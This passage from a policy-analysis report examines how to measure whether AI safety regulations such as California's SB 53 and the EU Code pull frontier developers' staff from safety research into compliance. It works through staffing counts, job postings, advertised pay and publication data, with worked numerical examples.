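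Even people who know the staff can disagree about how many were drawn away from technical safety research if they haven't agreed on how to count them. In the comments on Karnofsky's article, someone who hires for METR argued that the number was small, because only around two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in the field before joining. Another commenter listed 14 who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably otherwise be working on a related project. Much of the gap arose because the first commenter counted previous full-time jobs and the second counted years of involvement. An investigator who chose a criterion after seeing the names could have supported either conclusion.

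### Bounding the answer

Even with a good rule, hybrid work has no natural place in the displacement ratio. Investigators can calculate the ratio twice, counting all hybrid work first as research and then as compliance, and report both results. If P is the number of staff doing plain research, H the number doing hybrid work and C the number doing compliance work, and a zero marks the counterfactual, the two ratios are:

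Hybrid as research: d = −[(P + H) − (P₀ + H₀)] / (C − C₀)

Hybrid as compliance: d = −(P − P₀) / [(C + H) − (C₀ + H₀)]

After the rule, the company in the first section had 180 researchers and 70 compliance staff. Suppose 40 of the researchers do hybrid work, so P = 140, H = 40 and C = 70, and that without the rule the company would have had 150 people on plain research, 20 on hybrid work and 40 on compliance. Counting hybrid work as research gives d = −(180 − 170) / (70 − 40) = −0.33, which is crowding in. Counting it as compliance gives d = −(140 − 150) / (110 − 60) = +0.20, which is crowding out. The table adds two other counterfactuals for the same company.

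| Staff without the rule: research, hybrid, compliance | d with hybrid as research | d with hybrid as compliance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 20, 40 | −0.33 | +0.20 | Can't tell |
| 165, 30, 40 | +0.50 | +0.63 | Crowding out |
| 130, 20, 40 | −1.00 | −0.20 | Crowding in |

If the rule adds compliance staff on both counts, the two ratios are true bounds, because any other way of dividing the hybrid work gives a ratio between them. When one bound is negative and the other positive, they do not show whether the rule crowds research out or in. This happens when a rule reduces plain research but adds a larger amount of hybrid work, as in the first row. It can also happen when plain research grows but hybrid work shrinks by more.

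The bounds widen when a rule changes how much hybrid work a company does, regardless of the size of its hybrid team. If a company has 100 people on hybrid work and would have had the same 100 without the rule, the bounds are identical. The laws are likely to change the amount of hybrid work because they create a need for new tests.

Investigators can sometimes tell whether a rule increased or reduced research without measuring hybrid work precisely. In the first row, the rule removed 10 people from plain research and added 20 to hybrid work, so an investigator only has to judge whether more than half of the added hybrid work is research. If it is, the company did more research overall. The OECD's treatment of experimental power stations suggests a way to judge this. When a plant serves research and also supplies electricity, only the extra cost due to its experimental nature counts as R&D.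 For a new evaluation, this would mean counting as research only the time beyond what a routine test would have taken.

The bounds account for uncertainty about sorting but not for uncertainty about the counterfactual, which can be larger. If plain research in the first row could have been anywhere from 140 to 160 without the rule, the ratio could be anywhere from −0.67 to +0.40. Better sorting would narrow that range, but it might still include zero at a company that was already growing quickly.

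## Staff numbers, job postings and pay

Outsiders rarely get the time records that would show how a safety team divides its work between research and compliance. They can still learn something from how many safety staff a company employs, how many it is trying to hire and what pay it offers them. Job postings and pay can change within weeks of a new law, while staff numbers change more slowly.

### How many people work on safety

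The best-known attempt to count safety staff at the frontier developers is Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March. The companies had declined to give Parmy Olson any figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mint reprints the full column as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

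The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Some of these people probably don't work full time for the AI companies. But the search will have missed staff who say little about themselves online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low but declined to provide their own.

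Anthropic said the firm's figure for its staff, 119, "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. By July it said it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. Anthropic also told Olson that safety work was embedded across all its key teams, so it probably counts people an outsider would classify as product engineers or security staff. None of these figures separates research from compliance.

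In a 2025 attempt to count the whole field, including nonprofits, universities and government institutes, a researcher estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. Three years earlier, the same researcher had estimated 300 and 100. The estimates came from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and the final figure for each organisation was an educated guess.

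Readers objected that the count mostly covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name. They also objected that it includes too many people at broad institutes. An employee of one university centre, which was listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Another reader noticed that the new version also raised the estimates for earlier years, which suggested that the researcher kept finding people who had long been in the field. On that reasoning, the true number in 2025 could have been 50 to 100 percent higher than the count.

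The count also gives much lower figures for the developers than Glass.ai did. It lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total smaller than the number Glass.ai found at Anthropic alone a few months later. The figures differ mostly because the 2025 count was meant to include only teams working full time on advancing technical safety. An investigator who took its Anthropic figure as "before SB 53" and Glass.ai's as "after" would conclude that Anthropic had tripled its safety research in months.

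The growth rate from the 2025 count is no better as a pre-trend. The researcher fitted a curve that shows technical staff growing by 21 percent a year, but assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. In the fitted data, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. The curve therefore shows when organisations opened but not how quickly they hired. If a developer moved half its safety researchers into compliance, the next update would show the smaller number for every past year as well.

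Undercounting does less damage to the displacement ratio than one might expect. If a tally misses the same fraction of researchers and compliance staff, the errors cancel. They probably won't be equal, because a researcher who appears online as a "member of technical staff" is easier to miss than a head of regulatory affairs. Suppose a tally finds half of the researchers and nine-tenths of the compliance staff:

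Measured d = −(0.5 × change in researchers) / (0.9 × change in compliance staff) = 0.56 × true d

Both changes are relative to the counterfactual. The partial crowding out of +0.67 in the first section would appear as +0.37, too small but with the right sign. This only works if the tally misses the same fractions every year. So it would be more useful to repeat Glass.ai's search annually with the same rules, and sort the people it finds into research and compliance, than to do one very accurate count.

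### What the developers have told surveyors

For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked each developer to name its technical safety research teams, describe their work and give an approximate number of researchers and research engineers, counting each person once. The institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8, 2025, after SB 53 became law but before its duties began on January 1, 2026. It asked the same question for the summer 2026 edition, so the two sets of answers fall on either side of that date.

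| Developer | Answer in late 2025 | Answer in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seven teams and projects, no number | The same seven plus Preparedness, no number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more", no number | The same four "and more", no number |
| Google DeepMind | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | Did not take part | Two teams, no number |
| xAI | Blank | Not among the respondents |
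| Z.ai | Three teams, 20 to 30 people | One team, more than 10 people |

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a staff number. Its two answers cover different teams, which may explain why the figure seems to have halved. The first included a team for post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves, and much of that work may have little to do with safety. The second covered only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety.

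OpenAI's new entry is also weak evidence of growth. Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on catastrophic risks, and the company published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, well before the first survey closed. It may have just written a longer list the second time. Anthropic's list didn't change, but its teams could still have doubled or halved in size.

When asked in the first survey whether it had a plan for keeping highly capable AI under control, Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2026 it cited the compliance framework it had published under SB 53. The survey doesn't show whether a lawyer or a researcher wrote that framework, or what they would otherwise have done.

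The survey question would be nearly good enough to track crowding out if the companies answered it in full. It would still need a second line for staff who mainly do required testing, documentation and filing. It would also need to separate routine runs of dangerous capability evaluations, which the institute lists as an example of technical safety research, from the design of new tests.

### Why headcounts can mislead

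Developers have the records to answer such questions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used internal data to study how AI has changed the company's hiring, and Anthropic published the results in October. The study shows that a frontier developer is willing to publish detailed staffing figures when the subject suits it, but it did not report safety staff separately.

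A falling share of staff is weak evidence that a company has cut anything. Technical employees fell from 61 to 56 percent of Anthropic's workforce in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The company tripled in size over about the same period, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Together, these figures imply that the number of technical employees grew to about 2.75 times its earlier size. A safety team that doubled in that year would have lost a third of its share of staff.

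Fast growth also makes the date of a staff count important. If Anthropic's safety staff grew as fast as the company, the 119 people that Glass.ai found in March would have become about 170 by July, still short of the "hundreds" that Anthropic claimed, so growth alone doesn't explain the gap. Calculating a safety share requires safety and total staff counts from the same month. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a public database with staff counts for the frontier companies.

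Compliance work can grow without any new compliance staff. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of contracts processed per member of Anthropic's legal staff rose 3.1-fold, according to Financial Express. Contracts aren't regulatory filings, and some of the increase may reflect simpler contracts. But if compliance staff became more productive at the same rate, 40 of them would do work that once took 124. The company would have less need to borrow researchers for compliance work, and the number of compliance staff would stay the same.

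Staff moves between developers distort comparisons between them. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The following month, Bloomberg reported a move in the other direction in *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). Each move changes the difference between the two companies' staff counts by two but leaves the industry total the same. If a law led one developer to recruit from a less regulated rival, a comparison of the two would exaggerate crowding in.

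Departures are also hard to classify. The blogger Zvi reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, after leading the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch. A count by title would record one fewer researcher, because Zvi calls him that, but a count by task would mostly record one fewer compliance worker, because the task rule treats most report writing as compliance. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. In a team of a few dozen, four departures could outweigh any effect of the law.

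### Whom the developers are trying to hire

Job postings are public and dated, and they describe tasks as well as titles. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed roles open at the leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The largest category at both companies was sales and related work, which had grown over the previous year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

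The low research figures don't show crowding out. They include research on making models more capable, and the analysis has no separate category for safety or compliance. Growth in sales roles also pushed every other share down. Anthropic's openings outside sales fell from 83 to 69 percent of the total, so even if research had kept the same share of those openings, it would have fallen from about 14.4 to 12 percent of all openings. A ratio of research postings to compliance postings avoids this problem because sales hiring affects neither number.

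The data for such a ratio exist. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which Epoch updated on November 25, 2026. Companies delete old adverts, so an archive is necessary. Denain and Hutcheson compared March 2026 with a year earlier, so at least some evidence survives from before California's governor signed SB 53.

To turn the archive into an indicator, an investigator would first create one record for each distinct job, with the dates on which it appeared and disappeared, and merge copies of the same job in different cities. They would then sort the responsibilities in each advert with the task rule. Many jobs mix several kinds of work, so an advert with six research responsibilities and two compliance ones would count as 0.75 of a research role and 0.25 of a compliance role. The investigator would exclude jobs that involve neither.

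Reading job adverts is more reliable than searching them for keywords. For example, the page *Art Director, Claude* on the job aggregator hotfix.jobs summarises a posting for a commercial lawyer who supports "AI safety/research agreements" and sales contracts. A search for "safety" and "research" would count this lawyer as a safety researcher. The table shows how the task rule would sort this advert and four others.

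| Posting | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | Mostly hybrid | The work should produce new methods, and the laws cover these risks |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | Research or hybrid | It depends on whether the project serves a required risk assessment |
| OpenAI, editor of system cards | Compliance | The editor presents results that others have produced |
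| Anthropic, enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms | Compliance if the company's published framework promises this work, otherwise not counted | The analyst applies existing rules to particular cases |
| Commercial lawyer for safety and research agreements | Not counted | Most of the work serves contracts and sales |

The enforcement analyst is the hardest case to classify, because Anthropic was advertising 32 jobs aimed at preventing misuse in July 2026, according to Axios. Counting them all as compliance would change the ratio greatly. They also shouldn't be attributed to SB 53 without more evidence, since a company with a popular chatbot would want to prevent misuse anyway. An investigator should report the ratio with and without these jobs.

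Existing job boards don't separate safety research from related work. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind in a category that combines AI safety, policy and security. These totals would include jobs such as a policy manager who lobbies legislators or a security engineer who protects model weights.

Language models could do much of the reading of job adverts. In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse the postings of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and questioned most of Claude Code's findings. An investigator should also classify a random sample of adverts by hand and report how often the model agreed, if people might cite the measure in a policy debate. Hiding the adverts' dates would help, because someone who expects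 compliance jobs to increase after January 2026 may classify more of the later adverts as compliance jobs.

The plot should show the number of new research postings and new compliance postings in each quarter, with the ratio underneath. The counts are needed because the ratio alone doesn't show whether research postings fell or compliance postings rose. If a company goes from 20 research and 5 compliance postings to 20 and 10, the ratio falls from 4 to 2, although the company is seeking as many researchers as before. The plot should also show the ratio for each way of counting hybrid roles, and mark when each law was signed and when its duties began.

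The number of relevant postings will be small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its listings in March 2026, which implies about 700 in total and about 50 in research. Perhaps a third of those research openings concerned safety, though nobody has published a count. If a company posted 12 research jobs and 6 compliance jobs in a quarter, research would make up 67 percent, but with only 18 postings the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 88 percent. Investigators would therefore need data from several quarters or several companies.

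### What postings leave out

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A single advert for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none.

Some job adverts stay open for years. *OpenAI hiring trends*, from the small job-tracking site FirstIn, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's advert for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher for 2.0 years. Both predate all the laws at issue. If investigators count open adverts, each of these adds one research role to every month of the series, whether OpenAI hired 20 people through it or nobody. Counting only new adverts excludes these long-running ones, but it also misses any hiring done through them. This probably biases the ratio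 towards compliance, because a company is less likely to keep a permanent advert for a compliance job such as editing system cards.

Companies fill many jobs without advertising them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, one person's analysis of 69 openings at eight safety organisations in June 2026, cautions that much senior hiring happens through networks. Senior researchers' time matters most for crowding out, and a developer that promotes one to oversee its audits may never post a job.

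Research postings can rise while a research team shrinks, for example when a developer transfers ten researchers to compliance work and tries to replace them. An investigator who saw only the postings would take this for crowding in. Data on how long adverts stay open would help. When a company is short of researchers because demand for them is high, new research adverts should take longer to fill than they did before, and longer than adverts for other technical jobs.

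Anthropic's postings for junior technical staff had "fallen particularly sharply since December 2025", according to a study that NDTV quotes, as AI took over more of the coding. SB 53's duties began on January 1, 2026, so a plot of all research postings at Anthropic could show a drop when the law took effect even if the law had no influence on hiring. Comparing senior research postings with senior compliance postings would remove some of this effect.

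A comparison group could remove more of the other influences on hiring. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) analysed Chinese developers' adverts to infer their strategies, and the same adverts could show how research hiring changed at companies further from California's reach. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that these companies face binding domestic rules on content labelling and incident reporting. Their hiring may also respond to different technical and commercial pressures.

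### Pay as a sign of scarcity

Pay can reveal a shortage of experts before any team shrinks. This reasoning comes from Austan Goolsbee's 1998 study of American research funding. Most research spending goes on salaries, and scientists take years to train. When the government funds more research, employers compete for largely the same people, so a good part of the money raises their pay. Goolsbee found especially large wage increases among scientists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

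The size of the effect depends on how easily new people can enter the field. Let g be the percentage increase in spending on researchers' salaries, and ε the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. For small changes:

Increase in pay ≈ g / (1 + ε)

Increase in researchers ≈ g × ε / (1 + ε)

If ε, the elasticity of researcher supply, is 0, nobody new can enter the field and all the extra spending goes into higher pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent increase in spending raises pay by 6.7 percent and the number of researchers by only 3.3 percent. If ε is 2, pay rises by 3.3 percent and the number of researchers by 6.7 percent. Nobody has estimated ε for AI safety, but there are hints that it is low in the short run. Of the 69 openings in *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, 11 stated a minimum level of experience, and the median minimum was four years. People who start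 training after a law passes won't meet that requirement before the first audits are due. But 11 adverts is a tiny sample, and companies often hire people who fall short of the stated minimum.

Goolsbee's argument implies that higher public spending also raised pay at companies that received none of it, which made their own research more expensive. Headcounts at a single company would not reveal this effect. AI regulation could raise pay in the same way. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of $48 million for 160 safety researchers, or $300,000 each. If auditors and rival developers compete for the same experts and push pay up by 10 percent, the budget covers only 145 researchers. The developer loses 15 even if it adds no compliance staff, and the displacement ratio is then undefined because its denominator is zero.

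This also applies to nonprofits and universities, which the laws don't cover and which usually can't match a frontier developer's offers. If regulation raises pay across the field, their research shrinks too, so using them as a comparison group for the regulated developers understates the damage.

### Reading pay from job adverts

Outsiders can observe this kind of scarcity through the salary ranges in job adverts. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has required most employers to include a pay range in job postings since 2023. The ranges from three recent adverts are below.

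| Job | Advertised pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, a safety job that went to someone from Anthropic | $555,000 | Filled by February 2026 |
| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | $295,000 to $445,000 in base salary | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analysts | Mid to upper $200,000s | July 2026 |

The first job illustrates Goolsbee's point. OpenAI advertised a very high salary and hired an expert from Anthropic, so the industry had no more safety expertise than before, and Anthropic bore the cost of replacing the expert. Hiring someone from outside the field would have counted as a net gain.

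The gap between analysts' and researchers' pay is also informative, although the employers differ. The analysts' jobs call for expertise in subjects such as explosives or financial scams, and Axios reports that people with such expertise are choosing private companies over government. If the analysts come from government, hiring them takes few people away from AI safety research, and government agencies lose staff instead. If analysts' pay caught up with researchers' pay, that would suggest companies had started to look for the same people in both roles.

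Three adverts can't show a trend. To look for one, an investigator could use Epoch's archive to follow adverts for the same job in the same city and calculate how the midpoint of the advertised pay range changes. The midpoint for OpenAI's biology and chemistry researcher is $370,000. If it had been $340,000 a year earlier, the increase would be 8.8 percent. Pay for AI researchers in general may have risen in that time, so the investigator should subtract the increase for researchers who don't work on safety. If their pay had risen by 5 percent, safety researchers' pay would have risen by 3.8 percentage points more.

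The difference in pay between safety researchers and other AI researchers probably understates how scarce safety researchers are. Many researchers can move between the two fields, so a shortage in one raises pay in both, and the difference captures only part of the effect. Comparing safety researchers with software engineers might reduce this problem, but AI coding tools also affect software engineers' pay.

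Advertised ranges are also an imprecise measure of pay. The top of OpenAI's range is 51 percent above the bottom, so the company could offer new researchers tens of thousands of dollars more without changing the advert. The range covers only base salary, not shares, which can be worth a great deal at a company whose value is rising quickly. FirstIn tells users that the salaries on its site are what employers published, "not offers". So an unchanged range doesn't rule out a shortage. An increase is better evidence of one, because it means the company can no longer hire within the old range or expects not to be able to.

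### Measuring compliance labour from job tasks

The economists Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic found a way to estimate compliance labour across the American economy without asking companies about it. They started from government descriptions of the tasks that make up each occupation, and worked out how much of each occupation's work consists of complying with regulations. They then combined these shares with detailed records of the occupations and wages at individual workplaces between 2002 and 2014:

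Compliance share of the wage bill = Σ(s × w × n) / Σ(w × n)

A workplace's spending on compliance is the sum, over all occupations, of the share of the occupation's work that goes on compliance, multiplied by its wage and the number of people in it. On average, this spending was about 1.3 percent of the wage bill. The percentage peaked at around 500 employees, which suggests that very large employers can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more staff.

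The method would not work for AI developers in its original form. Official occupation categories are too broad to separate a researcher who studies how models deceive people from one who reruns a required biology test. Both would probably count as computer scientists and receive the same value of s. The task descriptions also represent the average worker in an occupation nationwide, so new duties at a handful of companies would hardly affect them. The workplace records are confidential, so an outside investigator would need official permission to use them.

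But the idea transfers well if job adverts replace the official descriptions. An investigator could take s from the responsibilities in each advert and w from the midpoint of its salary range. Suppose a developer posts three safety jobs in a month. Two are research jobs at $370,000, one with no compliance duties and the other with a quarter of its duties in compliance. The third is an analyst job at $270,000 that is entirely compliance. Compliance then accounts for $362,500 of the $1,010,000 in advertised pay, or 36 percent. By number of jobs, it accounts for 1.25 out of 3, or 42 percent. The share of pay is lower because the compliance job pays less, and it is the better guide to how much of a safety budget would go to compliance.

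This version measures the jobs a company is trying to fill, whereas the original measured the people it employed. It also relies on adverts describing the work accurately. A list of eight responsibilities doesn't show how many hours each takes, and a company that wants to attract researchers has a reason to put the paperwork last or leave it out. Interviews with a few people who took these jobs would show how closely the adverts match their working weeks. If they typically spend twice as much time on compliance as the adverts suggest, the investigator can adjust the estimates, as long as that ratio stays about the same from year to year.

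## Publications

Papers are the most visible product of safety research, and each comes with a date, a list of authors and a topic. If a law pulls researchers into compliance work, their company should eventually publish less safety research, especially on topics that no law requires companies to study. But papers come out long after the work that produced them, and companies choose which results to publish.

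### Building the indicator

An investigator collects everything a company published over some period from its website, conference proceedings and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They then decide which papers are about safety and what topic each one covers, usually from the title and abstract and often with a language model's help. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the investigator works out how much of each paper to credit to the company. Finally, they divide the safety total by the company's total output, because otherwise a company that published more of everything would seem to have shifted towards safety.

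The usual way to split the credit is fractional authorship, which gives each institution a part of the paper equal to its share of the authors. If a of a paper's n authors work at the company, then:

Safety share = Σ(a/n) over safety papers / Σ(a/n) over all papers

Under fractional counting, a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, adds 0.5 to OpenAI's total. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, applied this method to five companies and six American universities. The companies had an author on 383 safety papers, but their fractional total was 255. The share of their papers that were about safety changed little, from about 15 percent without weighting to 16.7 percent with it, because weighting also reduced the count of their other papers.

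Weighting matters more when a company's share of the work on its papers changes. Suppose a developer writes 20 safety papers a year, then moves some of its researchers to compliance and brings in university researchers to do half of the work on the papers. The unweighted count stays at 20, but the fractional count falls to 10, which better reflects the drop in the company's own research.

Fractional authorship is still a poor measure of effort. A paper with 30 authors, all from one company, counts as 1, while three papers, each written by two of the company's staff, count as 3 in total. The first paper probably took far more staff time. Since crowding out concerns staff time, an investigator should also add up the company's authors without dividing by the number of authors on each paper, which gives 30 for the first paper and 6 for the other three. Long author lists often include people who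 contributed little, so the actual effort lies somewhere between what the two counts suggest.

Neither count will track human effort well if AI does more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's R&D, up from almost none in February, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. "Leads" here means that Claude takes a task from a prompt to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. If AI doubled the number of papers each researcher could write, a company could move half of its safety researchers to compliance and publish as much as before.

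### What the counts show so far

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for every paper on developing AI safely that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They found 80 papers, about 31 a year. Of these, 39 percent were on better ways to train models on human feedback, and 24 percent were on mechanistic interpretability, which is research into what the numbers inside a model represent. Nine papers (11 percent) were on safety evaluations, the category closest to what the laws require. They found none on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers.

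They also considered how regulation would change this mix, about a year before the first duties began. They expected it to give companies a reason to develop evaluations that would satisfy regulators, and thought companies might prefer to do this work themselves so that they could shape the tests, possibly making them easy to pass. They saw few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives in three other areas: safety by design, risks from interactions between AI systems, and deliberately building small models that misbehave in order to study them. If the laws crowd in research, evaluation papers should therefore increase while these three areas stay small.

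Evaluation papers were already increasing before the EU's duties began. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Companies' safety work focused increasingly on testing, evaluation and alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend. The data end four months before the duties began. More evaluation papers in 2026 would be evidence of crowding in only if they increased faster than this earlier trend.

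The same data provide a baseline for topics that the laws treat differently. Strauss and colleagues found only about six company papers, after weighting, on how models influence people's behaviour, including persuasion and flattery. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation, but California's law doesn't. From such a low baseline, even a modest increase would be noticeable, though a single team could cause it.

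In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke called the fall the biggest surprise in the data.

The dates don't support reading that result as crowding out. The series ends in 2025, before California's duties began and only a few months after the EU's did, and Finke attributes Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly to its output around 2023. The sample is also small, with 86 Anthropic posts over five years, or about 17 a year. If half of 17 posts are about safety, the 95 percent confidence interval for the safety share runs from about 30 to 70 percent.

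The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities and concludes that it almost never does. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They counted a paper as safety research if aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems was at least as important as its other goals.

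| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but their share of conference papers grew only 13-fold because the conferences also grew. Two language models agreed on 85 percent of papers when judging whether the safety concern was central enough to count, so the exact shares are uncertain, but errors of that size couldn't produce a 13-fold rise.

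Nearly all of this growth happened before any of the laws could have affected it, so the table shows a steep pre-trend. NeurIPS, the largest of the ten conferences, takes submissions in May for a meeting in December, so even the papers it presented at the end of 2025 were submitted before the EU's duties applied.

The field's rapid growth makes it hard to choose a counterfactual for any one company. Suppose a developer published 20 safety papers in 2025 and 30 in 2026. If its output had been flat for years, 30 looks like crowding in. But safety papers at the ten conferences increased by a factor of 2.2 between 2024 and 2025. If the developer would have matched that growth without regulation, it would have published 44, and 30 looks like crowding out. The field's growth rate is probably too high a benchmark, because companies' output needn't follow that of universities, which have many more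 people who can switch topics.

The topics also changed before the laws took effect. Research aimed at understanding models, mostly interpretability, fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and testing models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of large language models. Someone who looked only at data from 2025 onward could easily mistake this continuing trend for companies steering their research towards legal duties.

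### How the counts go wrong

The results of each of these studies depend on where the researchers looked. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, searched Delaney and colleagues' data for work in his own area and found about half of DeepMind's output missing, as he wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024). Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had found the missing papers because their titles lacked the chosen keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He decided against adding them because doing so for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

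The exchange also showed that companies differ in what they call a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's short updates on its interpretability work because Anthropic's website listed them as a paper. They left out blog posts by DeepMind's team that Conmy considered comparable. Some of Anthropic's apparent lead in interpretability therefore came from how it labelled its web pages. Delaney and colleagues had already corrected their report once, after errors in their code excluded relevant papers.

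Finke's result for Anthropic has a similar weakness. A reader of a cross-posted copy pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program didn't search. Finke agreed and said he would probably need to produce a second version. The omission could make the safety share appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose Anthropic publishes 20 posts one year, all on its main site, and 12 are about safety. The next year the main site carries 30 posts, again with 12 about safety, and the alignment site carries another 15, all about safety. The safety share falls from 60 to 40 percent on the main site, but stays at 60 percent (27 of 45) across both sites.

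Differences in definition can change publication counts even more than missing sources can. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied which safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and counted robustness and explainability as safety. When Silva and Oduro compared that dataset with their own, they found that they had labelled only 27 percent of 1,882 of its safety papers as safety. They had put most of the others under the reliability of narrower models or under general machine learning. Neither definition is wrong, but figures from the two studies can't be combined in a before-and-after comparison.

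### What companies don't publish

The safety share of a company's papers can rise because the company has stopped publishing its other work. Commenters on Finke's article argued that AI companies publish very little of the research that makes their language models more capable. They also argued that DeepMind can freely publish its scientific work, such as work outside language models, which adds to its count of non-safety papers. Finke replied that he would expect successful results to appear after about six months. One commenter answered that frontier developers rarely share research that improves their frontier models' capabilities.

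If that is right, the denominator is a poor guide to how a company divides its effort. A company might run 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects every year and publish 15 papers from each group, so that safety makes up half of its papers. A year later, it decides that rivals are learning too much from its capability papers and publishes only 5 of them. The safety share rises to 75 percent, although no researcher has changed jobs. If the decision came in the same year as a new law, observers would credit the law with the increase.

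Companies also hold back safety papers, and the timing of DeepMind's restrictions complicates the study of the EU's law. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to obtain several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Evaluation research often produces such results.

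The EU's duties began four months after that report. Simply comparing DeepMind's papers from before and after August 2025 would therefore mean blaming the law for a fall that the company's own policy may have caused. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output on generative AI was already dropping steeply between 2023 and 2024. Some of that drop may reflect the company's growing focus on its Gemini products.

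Delaney and colleagues list more respectable reasons for keeping safety work private. A paper on making models resist attacks may show attackers what they need to defeat, so the group suspects that robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished. Some results would help rivals or foreign governments, and sometimes nobody wants to write a paper. If the laws mainly lead companies to do more security work of this sort, a paper count will miss the crowding in.

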